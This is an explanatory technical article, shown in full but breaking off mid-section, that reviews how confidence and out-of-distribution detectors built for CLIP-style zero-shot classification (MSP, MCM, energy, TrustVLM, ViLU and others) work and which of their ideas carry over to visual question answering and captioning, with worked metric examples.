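# Do error and out-of-distribution detectors built for zero-shot image classification work for visual question answering and captioning?

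## What are the two kinds of detector, and what are the two generative tasks?

Vision-language models are neural networks that process both images and text. Some score how well a text fits an image. Others take an image with a question or an instruction and write a reply. Both kinds make mistakes that look much like their correct outputs, so researchers have built detectors, which assign each output a number that a person or a program can use to decide whether to accept it or set it aside.

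Most of the best-known detectors come from image classification, where the model picks one label from a fixed list. It is much less clear whether they work when the model answers a question or describes a picture in its own words. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a classification detector called TrustVLM and say they have not yet extensively evaluated it on visual question answering or captioning. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Leveraging Data to Say No* that work on rejecting doubtful outputs has mostly dealt with fixed sets of answers, while most large models now operate without a fixed set of answers.

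This matters most to people who rely on the text and cannot check it. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran a two-week diary study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The app answered 22.2% of requests incorrectly and declined another 10.8%. Participants still rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5, and some of the errors were hard to notice, such as confusing a 100mg dose of a medicine with a 200mg one. Newer models still have this problem. In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) tested Google's Gemini-3-Pro with a tool for zooming in on the image. The model correctly answered 94.3% of the questions on V\* Bench, a benchmark of high-resolution photographs, but only 43.6% on VizWiz, a set of real questions from blind users.

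*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that blind users work around possible errors by retaking the photograph, running it through several apps or asking a sighted person. The apps rarely help users spot errors by, for example, showing a confidence rate next to the description, according to *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025).

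### How the models produce an output

A contrastive model scores how well an image and a text match. The standard example, OpenAI's CLIP, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives a direction in a shared space. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch, training raised the similarity between every image and its own text and lowered it for the mismatched pairs. The team had first tried training a model to predict the caption, but switched because it learned much more slowly. As a result, CLIP can score a text it is given but can't write one.

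Classifying with CLIP takes no training examples from the task at hand, which is what "zero-shot" means. The user supplies the class names. The text encoder embeds a sentence for each class, usually "a photo of a [class]", because single words were rare in CLIP's training data and often ambiguous ("boxer" is a breed of dog and an athlete). The image encoder embeds the picture. The program then computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each sentence, and a softmax turns these similarities into probabilities that sum to 1:

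$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f_x, t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\cos(f_x, t_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $f_x$ is the embedding of the image, $t_c$ is the embedding of the sentence for class $c$, the sum runs over all the classes, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a small constant that magnifies differences. The model predicts the class with the highest probability. That probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is also the simplest confidence score, a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be right.

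Suppose the classes are dog, cat and horse, and the similarities are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 (invented numbers). With $\tau = 0.01$, the value Dong and colleagues use, the gap of 0.03 makes dog about 20 times as probable as cat, and dog gets a probability of 95%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between similarities, so 0.18, 0.15 and 0.10 would also give dog 95%, even though every sentence fits the picture worse.

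A generative model writes its output. In the usual design, which Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, set out, a vision encoder turns the image into a series of visual tokens, a projector maps these into the input space of a language model, and the language model processes them together with the user's text. It then produces one text token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, the program picks one and appends it, and the next step takes the longer text as its input. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, given image $x$ and question $q$, is the product of the steps, as in the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026):

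$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x, q)$$

If "two" gets a probability of 0.8 and "dogs" then gets 0.9, the answer "two dogs" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, ignoring the marker that ends the text. This product is the free-text counterpart of MSP. The program can choose the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Random draws can give different answers to the same question, and semantic entropy measures how widely those answers vary in meaning.

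The two designs overlap in training. *Vision-Language Models for Vision Tasks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) surveys models that learn from contrastive and generative objectives at once. The difference that matters for a detector is that one design outputs probabilities over a known list, while the other outputs almost unrestricted text.

### Question answering and captioning

In visual question answering (VQA), the model receives an image and a question about it. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced an early large dataset for the task, with questions such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and defined a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. In the multiple-choice version, the model selects from a list of candidate answers, 18 in that dataset. Current benchmarks tend to label the options A, B, C and so on and ask for the letter, which is easy to grade by comparing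 it with the key.

Multiple-choice VQA is thus close to classification, and success on it is weak evidence of success on free text. Rosenthal and colleagues ranked seven models, among them Gemma-3, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, by accuracy with the options shown and again with the options removed. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.67 on V\* Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. Rankings of only seven models are noisy, and the comparison covers accuracy, not detectors. Still, if removing the options can change the order of the models this much, it isn't safe to assume that detectors perform the same in both formats.

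Open-ended answers need a rule for what counts as the same answer. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers per question and scored a model's answer as

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

after removing capitals, punctuation and articles. An answer that three people gave earns full marks, and an answer that one person gave earns a third. The strings have to match exactly. That was workable because 89% of the answers in the dataset were single words, and the team avoided softer comparisons of meaning because these tend to lump together words like "left" and "right". The weakness shows up in an example from the survey *Visual question answering* (2025), where the label is "dogs", the prediction is "dog", and simple matching can mark it wrong.

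Benchmarks now often use language models to grade the harder cases. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it matches the reference exactly, and has GPT-4o, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3.6-27B vote on the rest. Such judges can accept "dogs" when the reference is "dog", but they can also make mistakes that directly distort a detector's results. If they reject a correct answer, a detector that rightly gave it a high score is penalized.

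Captioning is the task of describing an image in a sentence or more. The generation procedure is the same, with a general instruction in place of the question. Grading is harder, because many different captions suit one image and a single caption can be partly right. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, review the measures in use:

- CIDEr compares the word sequences of a caption with those of human reference captions and gives more weight to the informative ones.
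- SPICE converts the captions into graphs of the scene and compares the graphs.
- CLIPScore needs no references. It is a rescaled cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and the caption.
- CHAIR looks for hallucination, meaning text that the image does not support, by checking the objects a caption mentions against those in the image. It covers only the object types of one dataset, COCO.

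None of these measures agrees closely with human judgement. On one set of expert ratings, Sarto and colleagues report a rank correlation with human judgement of 0.44 for CIDEr, 0.51 for CLIPScore, and 0.58 for the best measure in their comparison. They add that the conventional measures may work even less well on the longer, more detailed captions that recent models produce. Measures that use a large language model often agree better with people, but *BEiTScore* (2026) notes that they are slow to run at scale.

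All of these measures give a number, but testing a detector usually requires labelling each caption right or wrong. Sarkar and colleagues do this by setting a threshold on a similarity measure such as CIDEr. Moving the threshold changes which captions count as errors, so a detector's result on captioning depends partly on the threshold chosen. Sarkar and colleagues also try CLIPScore as a confidence score, so CLIPScore can be used to grade captions in one study and as the detector in another.

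### A wrong label, or no right label

The classifier with the classes dog, cat and horse might label a small fluffy dog "cat", even though the correct label was one of its options. Misclassification detection is the task of using a score to tell such wrong predictions from correct ones.

Suppose someone now gives the classifier a photograph of a bus, and "bus" is not on its list. Any label it outputs will be wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag such inputs. In older work, "out of distribution" meant unlike the training data, but this description no longer fits CLIP, because it was trained on so much of the internet. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the task for CLIP by the user's list: an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user named. The bus photograph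 is OOD even if CLIP can recognise buses, and it would stop being OOD if the user added "bus" to the list.

A score can do well at one of these jobs and badly at the other. In the softmax example, a bus with similarities of 0.18, 0.15 and 0.10 gets the same 95% for "dog" as a real dog with 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20. MSP can therefore separate a clear dog from a doubtful one but fail to flag the bus, while a score that keeps the absolute size of the similarity would show that none of the labels fits the bus. Dong and colleagues note more generally that methods designed for one task often perform poorly on the other.

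With free text, misclassification detection carries over fairly naturally as the detection of wrong answers or captions. OOD detection does not, because an open-ended question comes with no list of classes. Papers also use "OOD" to mean different things. Rodriguez and Rohrbach call five VQA benchmarks OOD because they differ from the data used to train the answering model and the detector. On these benchmarks, their detector mostly has to find wrong answers on unfamiliar data, which is a different task from finding images that belong to none of the listed classes.

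### Measuring a detector

Suppose a model makes six predictions and a detector gives each one a confidence score. The four correct predictions score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The table lists the predictions from highest score to lowest, and the last two columns of each row show what happens if the user accepts that prediction and all those above it.

| Score | Prediction | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
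| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | correct | 17% | 0% |
| 0.8 | correct | 33% | 0% |
| 0.7 | correct | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | wrong | 67% | 25% |
| 0.4 | correct | 83% | 20% |
| 0.3 | wrong | 100% | 33% |

**AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Here there are 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction scores higher in seven of them and lower in one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

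**FPR95** is the share of wrong predictions accepted when the threshold is low enough to accept 95% of the correct ones, so lower is better. With only four correct predictions, reaching 95% means accepting all four, which requires lowering the threshold to 0.4. This threshold accepts the wrong prediction at 0.6 and rejects the one at 0.3, so the FPR95 is 50%. For OOD detection, both measures work the same way, except that images from the known classes replace correct predictions and images from outside those classes replace wrong ones.

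In selective prediction, the system answers when the score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. The share of cases it answers is the **coverage**, and the error rate among those answers is the **risk**. For example, if the three highest-scoring of six predictions are correct and the fourth is wrong, accepting three gives 50% coverage with no errors. Accepting the fourth raises coverage to 67% and risk to 25%.

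**AURC**, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages the risk over all levels of coverage. With the formula in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) it is simply the mean of the last column, (0 + 0 + 0 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/3) / 6, or about 0.131. Lower is better, but zero is out of reach here: even a detector that put both wrong predictions at the bottom would get 0.089, because the model did make two mistakes. (Some papers rescale the number. Dong and colleagues multiply it by 1,000, so 0.131 would appear as 131.)

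AURC therefore depends on both the quality of the detector and the accuracy of the model, and one can improve while the other gets worse. If the model had got the prediction at 0.3 right and all six scores had stayed the same, AURC would improve from 0.131 to 0.103, because there would be one error fewer. AUROC would fall from 0.875 to 0.6, because the only remaining error would outrank two of the five correct predictions. If a paper reports only AURC, a gain that came from a better model can be mistaken for a gain from the detector.

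All three summary measures also depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would change none of them. As *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) points out, a good AURC therefore does not mean that the scores are calibrated, which would require that outputs scored 0.9 are right nine times out of ten.

Coverage at a fixed risk may be the most useful figure for someone who has to choose a threshold, and Rodriguez and Rohrbach report it next to AURC. In the example, the model can answer three of the six cases for a user who tolerates no errors, and five for a user who accepts one error in five answers.

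## How well do the detectors work in zero-shot classification?

The simplest detectors use only the similarities that a contrastive model already computes to pick a label. More elaborate ones add labelled images or a trained network. All the results below come from contrastive models, mostly versions of CLIP from 2021 and in a few cases SigLIP, a similar Google model from 2023. The usual version is CLIP ViT-B/16, whose image encoder divides the picture into patches 16 pixels wide. ViT-B/32 uses larger patches and needs less compute.

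### Five scores from the same similarities

Let $s_k$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence for class $k$, $z_k = s_k/\tau$ its logit, and $p_k$ its softmax probability. The table lists five common scores and their values for an image whose similarities to three classes are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20.

| Score | Formula | Value at $\tau = 0.01$ | Value at $\tau = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
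| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.993 | 0.350 |
| Maximum concept matching (MCM) | $\max_k p_k$ with $\tau = 1$ | n/a | 0.350 |
| MaxLogit | $\max_k z_k$ | 30 | 0.30 |
| Energy | $\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$ | 30.007 | 1.349 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | 0.041 | 1.098 |

Entropy is an uncertainty score, so a high value is a warning. For the other four, a high value means more confidence. (Many papers define energy with the opposite sign.)

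The temperature never changes which class scores highest, but it greatly changes the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.05 makes the top class about 148 times as probable as the second. At a temperature of 1, the same lead makes it only 1.05 times as probable, and its probability of 0.350 is barely above the chance level of one third.

The temperature can change the order of the images as well as their scores, and low scores are a problem only if the order changes. Suppose one photograph has similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10 and another has 0.30, 0.25 and 0.24 (invented numbers). At a temperature of 0.01, the first scores 0.73 and the second 0.99. At a temperature of 1, the first scores 0.356 and the second 0.346, so the order reverses.

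At the low temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the best class and its closest rivals. At a temperature of 1 the exponential is nearly a straight line over such small differences, and the score is approximately

$$\max_k p_k \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $s_{\max}$ the highest similarity and $\bar{s}$ the average over all classes. It measures how far the best match stands above the average. The first photograph clearly belongs to the list but could easily have the wrong label, since two classes almost tie. The second is more likely to show something that isn't on the list, since no class stands out much.

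Papers use the name MCM for both versions. Ming, Cai and colleagues introduced MCM as an OOD score in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022), and used a temperature of 1 unless they specified otherwise. In *ViLU* (2025), Lafon, Karmim and colleagues compute "MCM" with the temperature that CLIP learned in training, which makes it identical to MSP. Dong and colleagues report different results for their MCM and MSP baselines, most likely because their MCM uses a temperature of 1.

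The reported results fit this reading. For detecting wrong labels on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, Lafon and colleagues report an AUROC of 80.8 for what they call MCM. (These papers multiply AUROC by 100, so random guessing scores 50.) Dong and colleagues, using a slightly different CLIP model, report 81.0 for MSP and 69.7 for MCM. It is less confusing to keep the name MCM for the version with a temperature of 1 and call the other MSP, whichever name a paper uses.

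### Finding images outside the list

MCM works well at the job it was designed for. Ming and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known list and tested whether MCM could pick out images from four other datasets (one of plants and animals, two of scenes and one of textures) whose classes weren't on the list. With CLIP ViT-B/16, MCM reached an average AUROC of 90.8 and an FPR95 of 42.7%. The highest raw similarity, which ranks images exactly as MaxLogit does, did worse, with an AUROC of 83.6 and an FPR95 of 69.1%. Narrow lists are much easier, and MCM reached an AUROC of 99.9 with a list of car models.

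The softmax helps because an image from outside the known classes tends to be about equally similar to every class name, while the best match for an image from a known class is further above the rest. Under a formal version of this assumption, Ming and colleagues prove that the softmax with a high enough temperature gives no more false positives than the raw similarity. In one of their tests, the guarantee held for temperatures above about 0.65, a range that includes 1 but not the 0.01 normally used for classification.

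Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, studied why contrastive models do so well. Their detector adds sentences for things outside the list, such as "an unrelated object", and uses as many of them as there are classes:

$$S(x) = \frac{\exp(s_{\max}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s_k/\tau) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp(o_m/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is still the best match among the real classes, and $o_m$ is the similarity between the image and the $m$-th added sentence. If an image fits the added sentences, the denominator is larger and the score is lower.

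With this score, CLIP ViT-B/16 reached an average AUROC of 92.6 on the same four sources of outside images. The best detector built on an ordinary image classifier, a ResNet-50 with MaxLogit, reached 87.8. The advantage was smallest on textures (88.5 against 87.6). Lee and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of textures lie close to its embeddings of ImageNet photographs.

Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage to text, which lets the detector compare what an image means as well as how it looks. Their comparison can't really isolate the effect of text, because CLIP also had far more training data than the ordinary classifiers, which learned from ImageNet alone. Two results from Ming and colleagues are more informative, since both keep CLIP's image encoder and drop the text. A detector that measures the distance to the average image of each class got only 73.1, far below MCM. But a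 classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings got 92.3 with its energy score, slightly better than MCM. So good OOD detection with CLIP's embeddings doesn't require text. The main benefit of text is that users can define the classes without training images.

Lee and colleagues found that performance holds up under image noise and other common corruptions, but depends heavily on how the user words the prompts and drops when the text contains errors. Averaging several phrasings helps a little. With a larger CLIP model, Ming and colleagues cut FPR95 from 38.2% to 35.2% by averaging the embeddings of five templates, such as "a blurry photo of a [class]".

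### The same scores are worse at finding wrong labels

Dong and colleagues tested how well the scores detect CLIP's mistakes. They used ten datasets, including sets of flower, aircraft, car, texture and satellite images. CLIP ViT-B/16's average accuracy on the ten is 63.6%. The table gives the average results for the scores and for their own detector, TrustVLM.

| Detector | AUROC (higher is better) | FPR95 (lower is better) |
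| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 59.4 | 90.2% |
| MaxLogit | 65.0 | 86.1% |
| MCM | 72.5 | 77.3% |
| Entropy | 80.4 | 73.1% |
| MSP | 82.2 | 70.1% |
| TrustVLM with CLIP's image encoder | 84.7 | 63.2% |
| TrustVLM with DINOv2 | 87.0 | 54.5% |

MSP, the simplest score, beats all the scores from work on OOD detection. Energy falls below 50 on two of the ten datasets, which is worse than guessing.

The formulas suggest why. A husky labeled "malamute" is still a sled dog and fits the list well, so there is no reason to expect a low score from a detector that measures whether the image fits the list. The energy score even rises when a rival class comes close. At a temperature of 0.01, similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 give an energy score of 30.00. Raising the second similarity to 0.29 makes the label much more doubtful but increases the score to 30.31.

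Even within classification, a detector that works well on one kind of failure can do much worse on another. With the same model (CLIP ViT-B/16) and the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, MCM gets 90.8 for finding images that belong to none of the classes and 69.7 for finding wrong labels.

### TrustVLM compares the image with other images

All five scores compare an image with text. CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in two separate regions of the shared space, which researchers call the modality gap, and some classes are easier to tell apart by comparing images with images. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the margin between "dog" and "seaplane" is 0.13 when CLIP compares images with text and 0.29 when it compares images with images. TrustVLM makes use of this in four steps:

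1. Before deployment, the user collects 16 labelled images of each class. An image encoder embeds them, and their average becomes the prototype $P_c$ of class $c$. The encoder can be CLIP's own or a separate one such as DINOv2, which learned from images without text or labels.
2. CLIP labels a new image in the usual way. The MSP of this prediction, at a temperature of 0.01, is the first score.
3. The encoder from the first step embeds the new image as $E_x$. Its cosine similarity to the prototype of the predicted class $\hat{y}$ is the second score.
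4. The sum of the two is the confidence score:

$$\kappa(x) = \max_k p_k + \cos(E_x, P_{\hat{y}})$$

Suppose CLIP labels a dog "seaplane" with a probability of 0.90, and the picture has a similarity of only 0.15 to the average seaplane. The sum is 1.05. Another dog gets the right label with a probability of 0.70 and has a similarity of 0.65 to the average dog, for a sum of 1.35. MSP would rank the wrong label above the right one, and TrustVLM reverses the order. (The numbers are again invented.)

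On the ten datasets, the sum of the text and image scores has an AUROC of 87.0, compared with 82.2 for the text score alone and 77.2 for the image score alone. The gain varies widely between datasets. With DINOv2, AUROC rises from 85.9 to 95.1 on flowers and from 76.4 to 85.5 on satellite images, but it hardly changes on pets (89.9 to 90.1) or cars (82.0 to 82.1). An FPR95 of 54.5% is still high for practical use, since the detector accepts more than half of the wrong labels.

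With just one labelled image per class, TrustVLM already beats MSP, and the improvement levels off after about four. But the labelled images need to resemble the test images. When Dong and colleagues applied prototypes built from ImageNet photographs to ImageNet and four variants of it, which include sketches and artistic renditions, the average gain over MSP was only about one point of AUROC.

Wording matters here too. Changing "a photo of a [class]" to "an image of a [class]" raised AUROC from 90.5 to 93.4 on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. Dong and colleagues take such results as a sign of robustness, since the new wordings did no harm to AUROC on the three datasets they tried. Still, a change of almost three points is more than half of TrustVLM's average gain over MSP, so it would be risky to compare detectors that use different templates. (A variant of TrustVLM also uses the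 prototypes to change the predicted label, as the older method Tip-Adapter does, but all the figures above keep CLIP's predictions as they are.)

### ViLU trains a network to predict errors

Lafon and colleagues instead train a small network on examples of CLIP's right and wrong predictions. The network uses only CLIP's embeddings, and CLIP itself stays unchanged.

The main component is cross-attention, which combines all the candidate texts into one vector that depends on the image. Each candidate gets a weight according to how well it matches the image, and the output is the weighted sum:

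$$\alpha_j = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q v)^\top (W_K t_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad a = \sum_j \alpha_j W_V t_j$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the image, $t_j$ is the embedding of candidate $j$, $d$ is the length of the embeddings, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are matrices learned in training. If an image matches both "husky" and "malamute", both can contribute to $a$, so $a$ includes information about other likely labels that the predicted label alone would not give.

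ViLU then joins the image embedding, the embedding of the predicted text, and $a$ end to end. A standard neural network uses the combined vector to estimate the probability that the prediction is wrong. During training, the target is 1 for each of CLIP's errors and 0 for each correct prediction, and the loss gives errors more weight when they are rare.

ViLU works much better than MSP when it is trained on data from the dataset being classified. Lafon and colleagues tested both with CLIP ViT-B/32 on 13 classification datasets, and the average FPR95 was 29.9% for ViLU and 70.6% for MSP. On ImageNet, ViLU's AUROC was 89.5, against 80.8 for MSP, and it overtook MSP with only 2.5% of the training data.

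They ran a second set of tests on image-caption pairs from the web, with these results:

| Dataset | CLIP's accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ViLU | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ViLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC3M | 58.8% | 83.9 | 91.4 | 69.0% | 41.1% |
| CC12M | 73.5% | 88.8 | 95.2 | 58.8% | 25.2% |
| LAION-400M | 90.5% | 91.7 | 97.3 | 50.2% | 21.2% |

In these tests, CLIP chooses from existing captions instead of writing its own, so the results aren't evidence about captioning. For each image in a batch of 1,024, CLIP picks the best match from the batch's captions, and the prediction counts as correct if that caption came with the image. This is still classification, with the captions serving as long class names that change from batch to batch. The right answer is always on the list, and another image's caption counts as an error even if it describes the picture well.

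The tests show that ViLU can handle candidate texts that were not in its training data, and cross-attention makes this possible. Without it, ViLU's AUROC on CC12M drops from 95.2 to 88.9, practically the same as MSP's. On ImageNet, where the list of candidate texts never changes, removing cross-attention lowers AUROC by less than one point.

ViLU works much less well on new datasets without retraining. Lafon and colleagues trained it on CC12M alone and tested it on 12 classification datasets. Its average FPR95 was 68.6%, against 70.5% for MSP. In their results, ViLU did worse than MSP on four of the 12 datasets, and by more than ten points on cars (84.1% against 73.4%), although they describe it as consistently better. Most of ViLU's large advantage on labels therefore seems to come from training on the dataset it is tested on.

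### Newer detectors

Several other detectors from 2025 and 2026 also rely on labelled images. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a few images per class to learn better prompts and keeps MSP as the score.

*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to TrustVLM. A prototype is a single average, so it contains no information about how much the images of a class vary. Lin and colleagues therefore fit a multivariate Gaussian to each class, after compressing the embeddings to 128 dimensions because the fit is unstable in the full space. The detector computes how probable the new image is under the predicted class's Gaussian, compares this with the other classes through a softmax,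 and averages the result with MSP. On ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/16, its AUROC was 88.0, against 83.4 for TrustVLM, and it also scored higher on the other four datasets.

Neither method helped on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers. Using reference images from ordinary ImageNet, Lin and colleagues measured 76.1 for plain MSP, about 69 to 70 for two versions of their own method and 64.3 for TrustVLM. Dong and colleagues found that TrustVLM and MSP scored almost the same in a similar test, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But reference images that differ too much from the test images can evidently make a detector worse than using none.

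*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, September 2026) uses CLIP's internal activations to detect its classification errors. A sparse autoencoder, which is a type of neural network, rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as an acoustic guitar or a pool table. The detector averages each feature over the image, keeps the 300 strongest of 49,152, and passes them to a classifier that predicts whether CLIP's label is wrong.

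With CLIP ViT-B/16, FailSAE's AUROC was 93.9 on CIFAR-10, 85.6 on CIFAR-100 and 81.4 on ImageNet, higher than the four baselines in the comparison, which did not include MSP, TrustVLM or ViLU. The test sets also contained corrupted and adversarially altered images, so the 81.4 is not comparable with ImageNet figures for detectors outside this comparison. Ma and colleagues use "OOD errors" to mean wrong labels on blurred or noisy versions of ImageNet and CIFAR images, not pictures of new classes.

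A possible advantage of FailSAE is that it gives some idea of what went wrong. Of the 1,000 most often active features, 703 were specific to particular classes when CLIP was right, and 586 when it mislabelled a clean image. For the mislabelled images, more of the features had to do with style or were shared between classes.

TrustVLM, ViLU and these newer methods beat MSP or other baselines on many classification datasets, but they need labelled examples. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that clean prototypes for every class may not be available in noisy or open-ended settings. They think TrustVLM's core principles may be adaptable to question answering and captioning, but they have not yet tested this extensively.

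## Which parts of the detectors still apply when the output is free text?

Classification detectors rely on a fixed list of labels. With such a list, each label has one probability, only one label is right, a few photographs can show what a typical member of a class looks like, and an image that belongs to none of the classes is out of distribution. None of these assumptions holds for free text, though some have close replacements. Researchers developed most of the replacements on text-only language models in 2022 and 2023, and later applied them to models that also take images.

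### A list of candidate answers

MSP, MCM, energy and entropy all compare an image with a list of class names, which a generative model doesn't have. No program can score every possible output instead, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of just five tokens.

The closest replacement for the class names is a short list of candidate answers, which the generative model writes and a contrastive model scores against the image. The formulas work on such a list, but the result depends on which answers are on it. Suppose a picture of a sofa has a similarity of 0.30 to "a sofa", 0.30 to "a couch" and 0.20 to "a bench" (invented numbers). At a temperature of 0.01, "a sofa" and "a couch" get 50% each, so the MSP suggests serious doubt. Without "a couch" on the list, "a sofa" would get more than 99.9%. The list may also lack the right answer, and then the softmax can give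 a high probability to the best of the wrong ones, as it did for the bus.

MaxLogit avoids the problem with synonyms because it uses only the highest similarity. For a single caption, it ranks images much as CLIPScore does, so raw similarity is the only classification score that needs no list. But it was one of the weakest at finding CLIP's wrong labels, and it needs text that describes the picture, such as "a photo of a sofa". For answers like "two" or "yes", a program must first combine the question and the answer into a statement such as "there are two dogs".

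### One probability per token

A generative model gives a probability to each token, and a detector has to combine these into one number. Their product, the sequence probability, is the direct counterpart of MSP. Its main weakness is that it depends on length, since each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. The usual correction is perplexity, which averages over the tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_i\right)$$

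Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token and $L$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is an uncertainty score, and its lowest possible value is 1. It equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. (Some papers report its logarithm under the same name, among them Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*. This does not affect the order of the answers.)

The two scores can disagree about which of two answers is safer:

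| Answer | Sequence probability | Average probability per token | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tokens at 0.95 each | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 tokens at 0.80 each | 0.51 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The sequence probability favours the short answer and perplexity favours the long one, and neither is right in general. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that dividing by length amounts to assuming that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. This is reasonable if the extra words only turn "red" into a full sentence, but less so if every extra word is another chance to get something wrong. In their experiments, dividing by length made a large difference on a dataset with both long and short answers, and none on one where nearly all the reference answers were a word or a short phrase.

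Averaging can also hide doubt about the one word that matters. Suppose a model writes "The bus in the photograph is red", with a probability of 0.40 for "red" and 0.99 for each of the other six words. The average probability per token (the geometric mean) is 0.87. If the model had written only "red", it would be 0.40, although the colour is equally doubtful in both cases. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) describes using only the most uncertain token, which would give both answers a score of 0.40, but one unusual, harmless word can then determine the score. *HARMONY* (Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that uses only the first token, which makes sense for the answer "red" but not for a sentence that starts with "The".

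Mean token entropy looks at the alternatives as well as the chosen token. At each position it computes the entropy over the whole vocabulary, and then it averages over the positions:

$$\text{MTE}(y) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x, q)\,\log p(v \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x, q)$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. Perplexity is the same however the other 0.5 is distributed, but entropy is 0.69 if one other token has all of it and 3.80 if 500 tokens share it equally (all examples here use natural logarithms).

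All of these scores measure how predictable the words are, which depends only partly on the picture. In an example from Hoche and colleagues, a model shown a blue orange and asked its colour may confidently answer "orange" because of what it learned from text. A word can also get a low probability when there is no doubt about the object. If "sofa" and "couch" are equally likely, each gets at most half the probability.

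Wang and colleagues could compute token-based scores for open models such as Gemma 4, but not for Google's Gemini models, which do not give users the token probabilities. A detector for such models has to use the text alone.

### Answers with the same meaning

An image in class 17 cannot also be in class 29, as Kuhn and colleagues put it, whereas a sentence usually means the same as many other sentences. They introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. It has three steps:

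1. The model answers the same question several times, typically ten, with random sampling.
2. An entailment model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another, compares the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" is not a statement on its own.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ and computes the entropy over the groups:

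$$\text{SE}(x, q) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x, q)\,\log p(c \mid x, q)$$

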